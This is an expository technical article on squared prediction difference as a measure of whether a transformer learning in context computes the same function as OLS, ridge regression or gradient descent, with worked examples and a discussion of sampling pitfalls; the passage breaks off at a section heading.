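# Behavioural distance between learning algorithms as a test of whether they compute the same function

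## What it means for two learning procedures to compute the same function

Behavioural distance between learning algorithms measures how much the predictions of two learning methods differ when both are given the same training data. Machine learning researchers use it mainly to study transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer can pick up a new task from a few worked examples in its input, using a rule that nobody wrote down. One way to investigate this rule is to give the same examples to the transformer and to a textbook statistical method and compare their answers. The usual measure is the squared prediction difference (SPD), which averages the squared gap between the two sets of answers. A small SPD is evidence that the network and the textbook method compute the same function. It is much weaker evidence that they work in the same way, because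 two methods can compute the same function in different ways, even in problems small enough to solve by hand.

A learning algorithm takes a training set D and returns a predictor. D is a list of examples, each pairing an input x with its label y, such as a house's floor area and its price. The predictor is a function that gives an output for any new input. A query point is a new input for which a prediction is needed. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) write A for the learning algorithm, so A(D) is the predictor and A(D)(x) is its output at x.

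A learning algorithm A maps a training set D to a predictor A(D), which maps a query point x to a prediction A(D)(x). Two learning algorithms A₁ and A₂ compute the same function when A₁(D)(x) = A₂(D)(x) for every training set D and every query point x. Agreement on one training set is not enough, because the algorithms can return identical predictors for that set and different ones for another.

For most methods, the map from D to A(D) can be read in a program, but for in-context learning it is hidden. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate in-context learning with a prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat" and then presents "chien"; a capable language model continues with "dog". The network's weights stay fixed, so any learning happens while the network processes the prompt, and the examples in the prompt serve as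 D. Training the network is a separate, earlier process that sets the weights using a very large number of other prompts.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) point out in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that such a network, like a standard learning algorithm, takes examples and a query and returns a prediction. An ordinary statistical method could therefore also be called an in-context learner. The network differs in that an optimiser found its learning algorithm by minimising error over a distribution of prompts.

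### The regression test bed

The hidden map is hard to study in translation, because no one can write down the ideal predictor for two pairs of French and English words. Garg and colleagues therefore trained transformers from scratch on linear functions, where the ideal predictor has a formula. To make each prompt, they draw a hidden weight vector w of d numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, draw inputs x₁, x₂, … of the same length from the same distribution, and label each input with w·x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The prompt is the sequence x₁, w·x₁, x₂, w·x₂, and so on. The network predicts each label from everything before it, and training reduces its squared error averaged over all prompt lengths, so a single network learns to predict from training sets of every size up to the maximum.

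In Garg and colleagues' main experiments, d = 20. The transformer has 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters and trains for 500,000 steps on 64 prompts at a time. Akyürek and colleagues work mostly with d = 8 and prompts of 40 pairs.

Each prompt has its own w, so a network that memorised old weight vectors would do badly. Garg and colleagues trained their network on about 32 million weight vectors and found that even the best match among them for a new prompt would leave an expected error of around 0.2. After 40 examples, the trained network's error is below 0.001. This is good reason to treat the network as a learning algorithm rather than a lookup table, but it doesn't show which learning algorithm the network implements.

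If we fix the examples D and vary only the query, the network's outputs define its predictor A(D). We can then compare A(D) with the predictor that an explicit formula gives for the same D.

### Three ways to fit a line

The explicit formulas use X for the n × d matrix whose rows are the inputs, and y for the column vector of labels. A linear method picks a weight vector and predicts by taking its dot product with the query.

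Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the weights that make the sum of squared misses on the training set, ‖y − Xw‖², as small as possible. If there are at least as many examples as dimensions, and the inputs point in enough different directions, the answer is

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here Xᵀ is X with rows and columns swapped. The vector Xᵀy measures how strongly each input coordinate is associated with the label. The d × d matrix XᵀX measures how strongly the coordinates are associated with one another, and multiplying by its inverse corrects for those associations.

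With fewer examples than dimensions (n < d), the matrix XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. If the only example is x₁ = (1, 2) with label 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The standard convention is to choose the exact fit with the smallest norm, that is, the smallest sum of squared weights. These three candidates have sums of 25, 10 and 5, and (1, 2) has the smallest sum of all the exact fits. When the labels contain no noise, the minimum-norm fit recovers the part of the true w that lies in the directions spanned by the inputs and sets the rest, about which the examples carry no information, to zero.

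Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. It minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where λ is a positive number that the user chooses, and the solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a recent textbook treatment, presents λ as the control on a trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the coefficients small. The penalty also cures the problem of the missing inverse. As Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, explains, adding λ to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by λ, so none can be zero. The price is that ridge weights lean towards zero even when the true weights do not, in exchange for estimates that vary less from one sample to another. As λ shrinks to zero, the ridge solution approaches minimum-norm OLS.

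Gradient descent has no closed formula to evaluate. It starts from some guess, usually w = 0, and repeats the update

w ← w + t Xᵀ(y − Xw).

The bracket holds the current errors on the training examples, Xᵀ turns them into a direction in which the squared error falls, and the step size t sets how far to move. The number of steps is part of the method's definition. A single step from zero gives w = t Xᵀy, which leaves out OLS's correction for overlap between coordinates. Zhang and colleagues show that if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, with covariance matrix Λ, and t = 1/n, then the one-step prediction at x is close to x·Λw even with a great many examples, where w now denotes the true weights. The correct prediction is x·w, so one-step gradient descent and OLS compute different functions.

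Scaling conventions differ between papers, so two programs that both run "ridge with λ = 1" may compute different functions. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) divides the squared error by n before adding the penalty, so its λ corresponds to nλ in the formula above. Akyürek and colleagues keep a factor of 2 in the gradient step, which makes their step size half of t.

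### One function, several procedures

Conversely, procedures that look different can compute the same function. Mergesort and quicksort are a familiar example. Mergesort splits a list in half, sorts the halves and merges them, while quicksort picks one element and divides the others into smaller and larger ones. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) treats them as two algorithms for one computable function, since both turn any list into the same sorted list.

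Ridge regression offers a case closer to the subject. Take again the single example x₁ = (1, 2) with y = 5, and set λ = 1. The formula above calls for a 2 × 2 matrix. XᵀX has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and adding I gives rows (2, 2) and (2, 5). The determinant of this matrix is 2·5 − 2·2 = 6, so its inverse has rows (5/6, −2/6) and (−2/6, 2/6). Multiplying the inverse by Xᵀy = (5, 10) gives

w₁ = (25 − 20)/6 = 5/6 and w₂ = (−10 + 20)/6 = 10/6.

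Hastie derives another way to compute the ridge weights. They must be a combination of the training inputs, w = Xᵀα, with one coefficient in α for each example. The coefficients are α = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, where XXᵀ has one row and column per example and holds the dot products between inputs. With a single example, XXᵀ is 1² + 2² = 5, and adding λ makes 6. So α = 5/6, and the weights are 5/6 times (1, 2), which is again (5/6, 10/6).

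The results agree for every training set, because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) both multiply out to XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ. The intermediate steps differ, however. The first computation produces a 2 × 2 matrix, its inverse and the vector (5, 10), while the second produces only the numbers 5, 6 and 5/6. With 20 dimensions and 5 examples, the first inverts a 20 × 20 matrix and the second a 5 × 5 matrix. In genomics, where the inputs can have millions of coordinates, the calculation may be feasible only with the smaller matrix.

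Akyürek and colleagues describe another route, which takes in the examples one at a time and updates a running inverse after each, using the Sherman–Morrison formula. Hastie notes that plain OLS software will return the ridge answer if the user first adds d artificial examples to the data, one on each coordinate axis at distance √λ from the origin, all with label zero. For the small example, this means adding the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 0. OLS on the resulting three points gives (5/6, 10/6).

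Two different learning algorithms can agree on a single training set by accident. In the same example, one gradient step from zero with t = 1/6 also gives 1/6 times (5, 10), exactly the ridge weights. But if the input changes to (1, 0) and the label stays at 5, ridge returns (5/2, 0) and the gradient step returns (5/6, 0).

Hastie and colleagues prove that if gradient descent starts from zero, with a step size no larger than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, its weights converge to the minimum-norm OLS solution. A step size that small guarantees convergence to some least-squares solution. Every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a linear combination of the training inputs. The only least-squares solution of that form is the minimum-norm one.

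For the example, the largest eigenvalue is 5, so t may be at most 1/5. With t = 1/10, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining distance to (1, 2) at each step. The procedure never inverts a matrix, but it ends where the closed-form method does. This result depends on the step size and the starting point. With t above 2/5, the weights overshoot by more each time and diverge. Starting from (2, −1) instead of zero leads to (3, 1), which fits the example just as well but gives 3 at the query (1, 0), where minimum-norm OLS gives 1. Any finite run also leaves a small error, so in practice the two procedures compute the same function only approximately.

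### Levels of description

Theorists of computation call two programs extensionally equivalent when they compute the same function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects this criterion for sameness of algorithm as far too coarse, because it would equate an efficient method for finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of links that connects a network with the lowest total weight) with a brute-force search. An earlier paper with the same main title (2008) argues that no suitable equivalence relation on programs exists, partly because reasonable people disagree about whether two given programs implement the same algorithm. But sameness of function has an exact definition. Akyürek and colleagues use "learning algorithm" to mean only the map from training sets to predictors, so all the ridge procedures above are one learning algorithm in their sense. A network's mechanism is the set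 of intermediate quantities it computes and the causal steps that lead from them to its prediction.

Work on transformers takes its vocabulary for this distinction from the study of vision. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that a full understanding of an information-processing device needs three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register performs addition, which is appropriate because it fits what people expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods should not change the total. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register with quite different hardware.

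Philosophers still dispute what the computational level includes. In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain that most commentators include only what function a device computes, when Marr also wanted an account of why the device's environment calls for that function. In the regression test bed, the "what" might be minimum-norm OLS, and the "why" is that it is the best possible predictor when the labels have no noise and the weights are Gaussian.

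Akyürek and colleagues place their comparison of predictions at Marr's computational level and leave the question of how the transformer arrives at them to the algorithmic level. But behaviour can also provide evidence about the algorithm. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits, and he used evidence from human perception to reject one of his own algorithms for stereo vision while keeping the computational theory behind it. In the example above, gradient descent stopped after three steps predicts 0.875 at the query (1, 0), where the closed-form method predicts 1, so their predictions distinguish them. Predictions cannot distinguish the two routes to the ridge solution, because both routes give the same predictions in exact arithmetic.

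## Defining and estimating the squared prediction difference

Nobody can check that two learning algorithms agree on every training set and every query point, and a trained network would fail the check anyway, since its outputs only approximate those of a formula. The squared prediction difference replaces a match in every case with an average over random cases. Akyürek and colleagues define it as

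SPD(A₁, A₂) = E[(A₁(D)(x′) − A₂(D)(x′))²],

where E is an average over two random draws. One draw produces the training set D, with a new hidden weight vector each time and, in some experiments, noise in the labels. The other draw produces the query point x′, a fresh input from the same distribution as the training inputs and independent of D. Both algorithms receive the same D and the same x′.

The true label of x′ does not appear in the formula, so SPD measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the true label is 0 and the two algorithms predict 1 and −1, each has a squared error of 1, but the squared difference between their predictions is 4. Two algorithms with identical error curves can therefore have a large SPD.

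A transformer's prediction may also depend on the order of the examples in its prompt, which does not affect OLS or ridge regression. Because the examples are independent draws, every order is equally likely, and SPD averages over the orders. The variance of the transformer's prediction across orders therefore adds to its distance from any algorithm that ignores order.

### A distance between functions

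The square root of SPD is a distance in the mathematical sense, except that it ignores differences on inputs of probability zero. It belongs to a standard family of distances, which *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) defines for every p ≥ 1 as the p-th root of the average p-th power of the gap between two functions over the input distribution. SPD uses p = 2. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so one gap of 10 counts as much as a hundred gaps of 1.

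Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, apply the p = 2 distance to ordinary neural networks, such as image classifiers, whose inputs don't include a training set. SPD is the same distance, with the pair (D, x′) as the input instead of an image. Benjamin and colleagues stress that the average is taken over the data distribution, not uniformly over all possible inputs. SPD therefore depends on the distribution as well as the two algorithms, and the same two algorithms can be close under one distribution and far apart under another.

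The triangle inequality holds for the square root but not for SPD itself. Consider three algorithms that ignore their data and always predict 0, 1 and 2. The SPD from the first to the second is 1, from the second to the third 1, and from the first to the third 4, which is more than 1 + 1. The roots are 1, 1 and 2, and 2 ≤ 1 + 1. For the general proof, let f be the gap between A₁ and A₂ and g the gap between A₂ and A₃, so that the gap between A₁ and A₃ is f + g. Then

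E[(f + g)²] = E[f²] + 2E[fg] + E[g²].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives E[fg] ≤ √E[f²] · √E[g²], so the right-hand side is at most (√E[f²] + √E[g²])². Taking square roots gives the result. This result is useful because a known distance between two textbook algorithms limits how much a network's distance to one can differ from its distance to the other.

An SPD of zero means that the algorithms agree with probability one, which is slightly weaker than agreeing everywhere. Suppose an algorithm returns the OLS prediction unless the query exactly equals one of the training inputs, in which case it returns 1,000. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution, an exact repeat has probability zero, so the SPD between this algorithm and OLS is zero. If both algorithms instead vary continuously with D and x′, and the distribution reaches every region of the input space, as the Gaussian does,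 an SPD of zero does imply agreement everywhere. Even then, a small positive SPD does not guarantee that their predictions are close everywhere.

*LLM DNA* (2025) gives a version of this distance for language models. It assigns a probability to each sequence in a finite set of inputs, then defines the distance between two models as the square root of the probability-weighted sum of squared differences between their outputs. It argues that this distance makes the set of models a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles like those of ordinary geometry. Strictly, the argument needs every sequence to have positive probability, because otherwise two different models could be at distance zero.

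When the outputs are probabilities, a divergence between probability distributions often replaces the squared difference. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) computes a divergence between a transformer's next-symbol probabilities and those of each of four reference predictors. The comparison has the same form, but a divergence may not be symmetric or obey the triangle inequality.

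### From predictions to weights

For linear predictors and standard normal queries, SPD equals the average squared distance between the weights. Suppose A₁(D) has weights w₁ and A₂(D) has weights w₂, and let v = w₁ − w₂. The gap at x′ is v·x′, and its square is vᵀx′x′ᵀv. D fixes v, and x′ is independent of D, so averaging over queries leaves vᵀE[x′x′ᵀ]v. Each coordinate of a standard normal query has a mean square of 1, and different coordinates are uncorrelated, so E[x′x′ᵀ] is the identity matrix. What remains is vᵀv, and averaging over training sets gives

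SPD(A₁, A₂) = E‖w₁ − w₂‖².

In the earlier example with the single input (1, 2) and label 5, the OLS weights (1, 2) and the ridge weights (5/6, 10/6) differ by (1/6, 2/6). The average squared difference between their predictions over standard normal queries is therefore 5/36, or about 0.14.

If the queries have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the same steps give E[vᵀΣv]. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) uses this form for the prediction error of a linear estimator. A strong disagreement between two algorithms about a weight may then have little effect on SPD if the corresponding input coordinate hardly varies.

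A transformer has no weight vector for the task in its prompt, but its predictions imply one. Akyürek and colleagues fix D, draw a collection of unlabelled queries x′ᵢ, record the prediction at each, and find the weights that best reproduce these predictions by least squares:

ŵ = the w that minimises Σᵢ(A(D)(x′ᵢ) − w·x′ᵢ)².

The implicit linear weight difference (ILWD) is the average of ‖ŵ₁ − ŵ₂‖² over training sets and collections of queries, where ŵ₁ and ŵ₂ are the implied weights, obtained by fitting a linear function to each algorithm's predictions on the queries. For an algorithm that is linear by construction, such as ridge regression, Akyürek and colleagues use its actual weights. The method needs at least d queries, where d is the input dimension. With exactly d linearly independent queries, some weight vector fits any outputs perfectly, so only a larger collection can show whether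 the predictor is linear.

SPD and ILWD differ by the part of the predictions that no linear function captures. With a great many standard normal queries, the leftover r(x′) = A(D)(x′) − ŵ·x′ is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x′. When the other algorithm is linear with weights w, the cross term therefore vanishes, and for each D

average squared gap = ‖ŵ − w‖² + E[r(x′)²].

A network that added 1 to every OLS prediction would have the same implied weights as OLS and an ILWD close to zero, but its SPD from OLS would be 1. A small ILWD therefore does not rule out a large difference in predictions. An ILWD close to the SPD indicates that the difference comes mostly from the weights.

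Another way to recover weights is to differentiate the prediction. The sensitivity ∂ŷ/∂x lists how fast the prediction ŷ changes with each coordinate of the query x. For a linear predictor, it equals the weight vector at every query. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) compares a small trained transformer with gradient descent using three averages over 10,000 tasks: the size of the gap between predictions, the length of the difference between the two sensitivities, and the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the sensitivities point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Garg and colleagues use the cosine to compare their transformer's sensitivity with the part of the true weight vector w that can be determined from the examples.

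The first of von Oswald and colleagues' averages is close to SPD but not interchangeable with it, because it averages the absolute gap rather than the squared gap. It is never larger than the square root of SPD, and is about 0.8 times that root if the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero. The ratio is much smaller when most gaps are tiny and a few are huge.

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) apply the three averages to classification. Each class has its own output and therefore its own sensitivity, so they average the sensitivity measures over the classes. They also plot the transformer's loss against that of a gradient step for 512 separate contexts, to see whether the points lie on the diagonal. Such a plot can reveal a few contexts with large disagreements that an average would hide. But the loss depends only on the probability of the correct class.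 With five classes, as in their task, two predictors can have equal losses and still divide the remaining probability differently. This is a reason to plot the entropy of the predictions as well, as they do.

Sensitivities describe how a predictor behaves very close to a query, and two predictors with similar outputs can have very different slopes there. Adding 0.01·sin(1000x₁) to a predictor, where x₁ is the first coordinate of the query, never changes its output by more than 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Adding a constant changes the predictions but not the slopes.

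### One example in eight dimensions

All of these quantities can be calculated exactly when there is a single training example. Let d = 8 and n = 1, with no noise and standard normal weights, inputs and queries. Let x₁ be the training input, s = ‖x₁‖² the sum of its eight squared coordinates, and y₁ = w·x₁ its label. The average of s is d = 8, and the average of s² is d² + 2d = 80.

Minimum-norm OLS has weights y₁x₁/s. One gradient step from zero has weights αy₁x₁, where α is the step size, called t in the previous section. The difference between them is (α − 1/s)y₁x₁, with squared length (α − 1/s)²y₁²s. For a fixed x₁, the average of y₁² over the hidden weights is s, so the average squared length is (α − 1/s)²s², which simplifies to (αs − 1)². Averaging over x₁ then gives

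SPD = 1 − 2α·8 + α²·80 = 1 − 16α + 80α².

| Step size α | SPD from OLS | Cosine between weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | undefined |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 1 |

The SPD from OLS is smallest at α = 0.1, where it is 0.2. No step size brings it to zero, because OLS divides by the actual squared length of each input and a fixed α doesn't adjust to that length. With α = 0 the algorithm always predicts 0 and the SPD is 1, and a step size of 0.2 brings it no closer to OLS.

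The cosine is 1 for every positive α, since both weight vectors point along y₁x₁. It measures only direction, and with one example, every method that builds its weights from the training inputs must put them on the same line. The cosine is therefore still 1 at a step size of 0.5, which overshoots badly.

Ridge regression has weights y₁x₁/(s + λ). Its difference from OLS is y₁x₁ multiplied by λ/(s(s + λ)), and the same averaging over the hidden weights gives

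SPD = E[λ²/(s + λ)²] ≤ λ²E[1/s²].

For eight dimensions, E[1/s²] = 1/((8 − 2)(8 − 4)) = 1/24. With λ = 0.1, the SPD between ridge regression and OLS is at most 0.01/24, or about 0.0004. This is at least 480 times smaller than the SPD between the best single gradient step and OLS. If a network's SPD from OLS at n = 1 were 0.001, this would count against a single gradient step but would hardly help to decide between OLS and ridge. How small an SPD must be to distinguish between candidate algorithms depends on how far apart they are.

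The square root of the SPD is 0.447 between OLS and the best gradient step, and at most 0.021 between OLS and ridge. By the triangle inequality, the square root of the SPD between ridge and the gradient step must be between 0.426 and 0.468, so the SPD itself is between about 0.18 and 0.22.

These values hold only for standard normal inputs. If the training input were three times as long and the query were still standard normal, s would become 9s and the SPD between OLS and the gradient step with α = 0.1 would rise from 0.2 to 51.4.

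### Scale and the number of examples

The raw SPD grows with the size of the labels. With standard normal weights and inputs in d dimensions, the average of (w·x′)² is d, so an algorithm that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 8 when d = 8 and 20 when d = 20. Garg and colleagues divide squared errors by d, which gives the zero predictor a score of 1 in any dimension. Akyürek and colleagues also divide SPD and ILWD by d. At d = 8, a normalised SPD of 0.01 is a raw SPD of 0.08, so the typical gap between predictions is √0.08, or about 0.28. This is a tenth of the typical label size, which is √8, or about 2.8.

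Dividing by the input dimension d scales the zero predictor's squared error to 1 only when the weights and inputs have unit variance. Von Oswald and colleagues draw each of ten input coordinates uniformly between −1 and 1, so each coordinate has variance 1/3. The zero predictor's squared error is then 10/3, and dividing it by 10 leaves 1/3. Dividing by the mean squared label works in general.

Even a normalised SPD can be small because both algorithms predict values near zero. With one example in eight dimensions, a predictor that always outputs zero has a normalised distance of 1/8 from OLS, even though it ignores the data. A relative distance, which divides by the gap between two reference algorithms, corrects for this.

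Akyürek and colleagues plot SPD separately for each number of examples, since one pair of algorithms can be close at one n and distant at another. The gradient step shows how much this matters. For general n its weights are αXᵀXw. The OLS weights are w itself when n ≥ d, and the projection of w onto the span of the inputs when n < d. For standard normal inputs the trace of XᵀX (the sum of its diagonal entries) averages nd, and the trace of its square averages nd(n + d + 1). It follows that

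SPD/d = min(n, d)/d − 2αn + α²n(n + d + 1).

With d = 8 and α = 0.1, this equals 0.025 at n = 1, 0.22 at n = 4, 0.76 at n = 8 and 12.6 at n = 40. A step size that suits one example is far too large for forty, because each additional example adds to Xᵀy. Akyürek and colleagues average SPD over the underdetermined region, n < d, when they need a single number. For this gradient step, the normalised average from n = 1 to n = 7 is 0.26, but the individual values range from 0.025 to 0.595.

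### Estimating SPD by sampling

A trained transformer's predictions have no formula, so its SPD has to be estimated from a sample. The procedure for a chosen n is as follows.

1. Draw a hidden weight vector w and n inputs, and compute the labels. This is D.
2. Draw one query point x′ from the query distribution.
3. Give the same D and x′ to both algorithms and record the squared gap g between their predictions.
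4. Repeat with fresh draws until there are N squared gaps.
5. Take their mean as the estimate of SPD.
6. Compute the standard deviation of the N squared gaps and divide it by √N. This is the standard error, and the mean plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% interval.

Repeating the estimate for other values of n gives a curve. A single prompt of 40 pairs supplies one squared gap for each n from 0 to 39, because a transformer trained in the regression test bed predicts every label in turn. The gaps from one prompt depend on the same weight vector, so neighbouring points on the curve rise and fall together, but the gaps at any one n are independent across prompts.

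The pairing in step 3 is essential. If OLS were compared with itself on separate draws, without noise and with n ≥ d, the two predictions would be independent labels, each with variance d. Their mean squared difference would be 2d, or 16 in eight dimensions, whereas with paired draws it is zero.

In the example with n = 1 and α = 0.1, the squared gap has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.95. The distribution is very skewed, with many values near zero and a few large ones. With N = 100 draws, the standard error is 0.095, nearly half the mean. With N = 10,000, it is 0.0095, about 5% of the mean. Halving the standard error takes four times as many draws.

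Benjamin and colleagues find that a few hundred examples usually bring the estimate within a few per cent, using confidence bounds computed from the standard deviation over single examples. Their networks classify images, and every output lies between 0 and 1, which limits how large a single gap can be. In the regression example, 300 draws would leave a standard error of 27%. Benjamin and colleagues also find that the number of examples needed varies with the pair of networks. The standard deviation grows in proportion to the distance when they compare a network before and after one training update, but it is larger relative to the distance when they compare a network early in training with its starting point.

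Garg and colleagues average over 1,280 prompts and bootstrap their confidence intervals. They resample the prompts with replacement, recompute the mean, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how much the mean varies.

Running several queries on each training set takes little compute, but it does not multiply the sample size, because gaps that share a D are not independent. A training set on which the algorithms disagree tends to produce large gaps at every query. In the same example, 100 training sets with 100 queries each give a standard error of 0.053, against 0.0095 for 10,000 independent pairs. Treating the 10,000 gaps as independent would therefore make the estimate look more than five times as precise as it is. Averaging the gaps within each training set and computing the standard error from the 100 averages avoids this error.

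*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) takes the extreme case of a single training set. It fixes 50 examples, queries a trained transformer at 100 evenly spaced points between −3 and 3, and plots the resulting curve beside the least-squares line. The two lie close together. The plot shows A(D) clearly for that D, including any bends that an average would hide, but it doesn't show how the agreement varies across training sets.

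### Noisy labels near n = d

The standard error is meaningful only if the squared gaps have a finite mean and variance. With noisy labels and OLS as one of the algorithms, they may have neither. Suppose the labels are w·x + ε, where ε is normal noise with variance σ². Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive the exact expected squared error of minimum-norm OLS for standard normal inputs. When n is at least d + 2, the error relative to the noise-free label is

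σ²d/(n − d − 1).

With d = 8 and σ = 1, the expected error is 0.26 at n = 40, 1.14 at n = 16 and 8 at n = 10. It is infinite when n is d − 1, d or d + 1 (here 7, 8 or 9 examples), and finite again with fewer examples.

The case d = 1, n = 1 shows the cause. OLS fits a line through the origin and one point, with slope y/x = w + ε/x. When x is close to zero, the noise can make the slope very large. Such inputs are rare, but they dominate the mean because the average of 1/x² over a standard normal x is infinite. In higher dimensions, the same thing happens when the inputs nearly fail to span some direction. In Belkin and colleagues' proof, the error involves the reciprocal of a chi-squared variable, which is a sum of k squared standard normal numbers. The reciprocal has mean 1/(k − 2) when k is above 2 and an infinite mean otherwise. Since k is 1 at n = d and 2 with one example more or fewer,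 the mean is infinite in all three cases.

The SPD between OLS and any algorithm with finite expected error is then also infinite. If it were finite, the expected error of OLS would be finite too, by the triangle inequality.

A program will still print a finite average, because any finite sample has a finite mean, but the average does not converge as draws are added. At n = d, ten times as many draws will typically give an average about ten times as large. At n = d − 1 and n = d + 1, the average grows only logarithmically, so it can appear to have converged. The usual standard error is unreliable over a wider range, from n = d − 3 to n = d + 3 (5 to 11 examples in eight dimensions), because the variance of the squared gaps is infinite there.

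In their experiment with noisy labels at d = 20, Garg and colleagues plot the error of their transformer and of least squares, and both curves peak near n = 20. By Belkin and colleagues' result, the true least-squares error is infinite at 19, 20 and 21 examples. The height of the plotted least-squares peak therefore depends on how many prompts were used and which ones were sampled, and only the peak's location is informative.

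With ridge regression, the expected squared error stays finite for any λ above zero, even with noisy labels and nearly singular inputs, because the length of the weight vector is at most ‖y‖/(2√λ). A comparison on noisy data can use ridge as the reference, leave out values of n near d, or report the median squared gap, which always exists but is a different quantity from SPD. Without label noise, OLS also avoids infinite expected error, since it recovers w exactly once n reaches d.

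### Rare inputs

A finite SPD can still hide a serious but rare disagreement. Suppose a network matches OLS except on one input in a million, where its prediction differs by 10. These differences add 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001 to the SPD, less than the SPD of about 0.0004 between OLS and ridge in the example with n = 1. The network might, for example, fail only on queries longer than 6.5. In eight dimensions, about one standard normal query in a million is that long, while a typical length is 2.8.

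A sample of 10,000 draws will usually miss the failure, since the chance that it includes no such input is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 99%. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single hit adds 100/10,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, a hundred times the failure's true contribution. When there is no hit, neither the standard error nor the bootstrap can reveal the failure, because both use only the gaps in the sample. A 95% chance of at least one hit requires about three million draws.

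Large gaps can still contribute to SPD even if none appear in a sample. If 10,000 draws contain no gap as large as 10, the 95% upper limit on the frequency of such gaps is about 3 in 10,000. Gaps of exactly 10 at that frequency would add 0.03 to SPD.

A known SPD limits how often large gaps occur. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a gap of size t or more is at most SPD/t². With an SPD of 0.0004, gaps of 1 or more occur in at most 4 cases in 10,000, and gaps of 10 or more in at most 4 in a million. These limits hold only under the distribution used to define the SPD. If long queries were common, the network that fails on them could have an SPD from OLS approaching 100.

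## Choosing reference algorithms and data that separate them

A small SPD between a network and a reference algorithm is informative only if other plausible algorithms would have had a larger one. With plenty of clean data, most sensible methods agree. *Ordinary Least Squares is a Special Case of Transformer* (2026) trains a small linear transformer on 500 samples of y = 2x + ε, where the noise ε has variance 10⁻⁴, and reports that its output converges to the OLS fit. If the inputs are standard normal, the OLS slope will be within about 0.001 of 2, and ridge regression with λ = 1 gives a slope of about 1.996. The two lines would look the same on a plot, so the outputs are weak evidence for OLS over ridge. The paper also inspects the trained parameters, so its case for OLS doesn't depend on outputs alone.

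### The list of references

Akyürek and colleagues compare their transformer with OLS, ridge regression, one gradient step on all the examples, one pass of stochastic gradient descent (which updates the weights after each example) and two nearest-neighbour methods. One nearest-neighbour method averages the labels of the three training inputs closest to the query, and the other gives closer inputs more weight. Neither uses the fact that the labels are linear in the inputs, and the result of the stochastic pass depends on the order of the examples. A network that matches only OLS of these algorithms has therefore passed several different tests.

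The reference algorithm closest to a network may still be far from it, so we need the distance itself, not just the ranking, to judge whether it describes the network. To find out how large a transformer must be to match OLS, Akyürek and colleagues check whether its SPD from OLS is smaller than its SPD from ridge regression with λ = 0.1. A network that added 1 to every OLS prediction would pass this test. With one example in eight dimensions, its SPD would be 1 from OLS and at most 1.0004 from ridge. An algorithm that always predicts zero would be at least as close.

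The list of reference algorithms may also lack the right one. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on regression prompts whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5. With 20 examples, the transformer comes close to the lowest possible error on both kinds of prompt and does better than ridge regression with any fixed penalty λ. If the list contained only ridge with fixed penalties, the best match would be a compromise between penalties, even though no single penalty describes the network. The list needs a method that adapts to the noise level. One option is to fit ridge with several penalties and choose between them using held-out examples, which Bai and colleagues prove a transformer can do. Another is the optimal predictor for the mixture, which averages the two ridge predictions, weighted by the probability of each noise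 level given the prompt.

### The number of examples

When the labels contain no noise, n ≥ d and the inputs span the space, only one linear function fits the data. Every linear method that fits the data exactly must return that function, so agreement with OLS shows only that the network has found the exact fit. When n < d, many linear functions fit exactly, and the network's predictions show which one it returns.

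Gradient descent can start from the vector of eight ones instead of zero. If it runs until it converges, it fits the training data exactly for every n up to 8, as minimum-norm OLS does, but its final weights keep the part of the starting vector that lies outside the span of the inputs. The starting vector has squared length 8, and on average a fraction n/8 of that lies in the span of n random inputs, so the SPD between the two methods is 8 − n for n up to 8 and zero after that. A comparison made only at n = 40 would find no difference between them, which is a good reason to average over the underdetermined region, as Akyürek and colleagues do.

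Even with few examples, some algorithms are hard to tell apart. OLS and ridge with λ = 0.1 make nearly the same predictions at n = 1. To separate them, an experimenter can increase the penalty, use values of n near the input dimension d, or add noise to the labels.

### Label noise and prior variance

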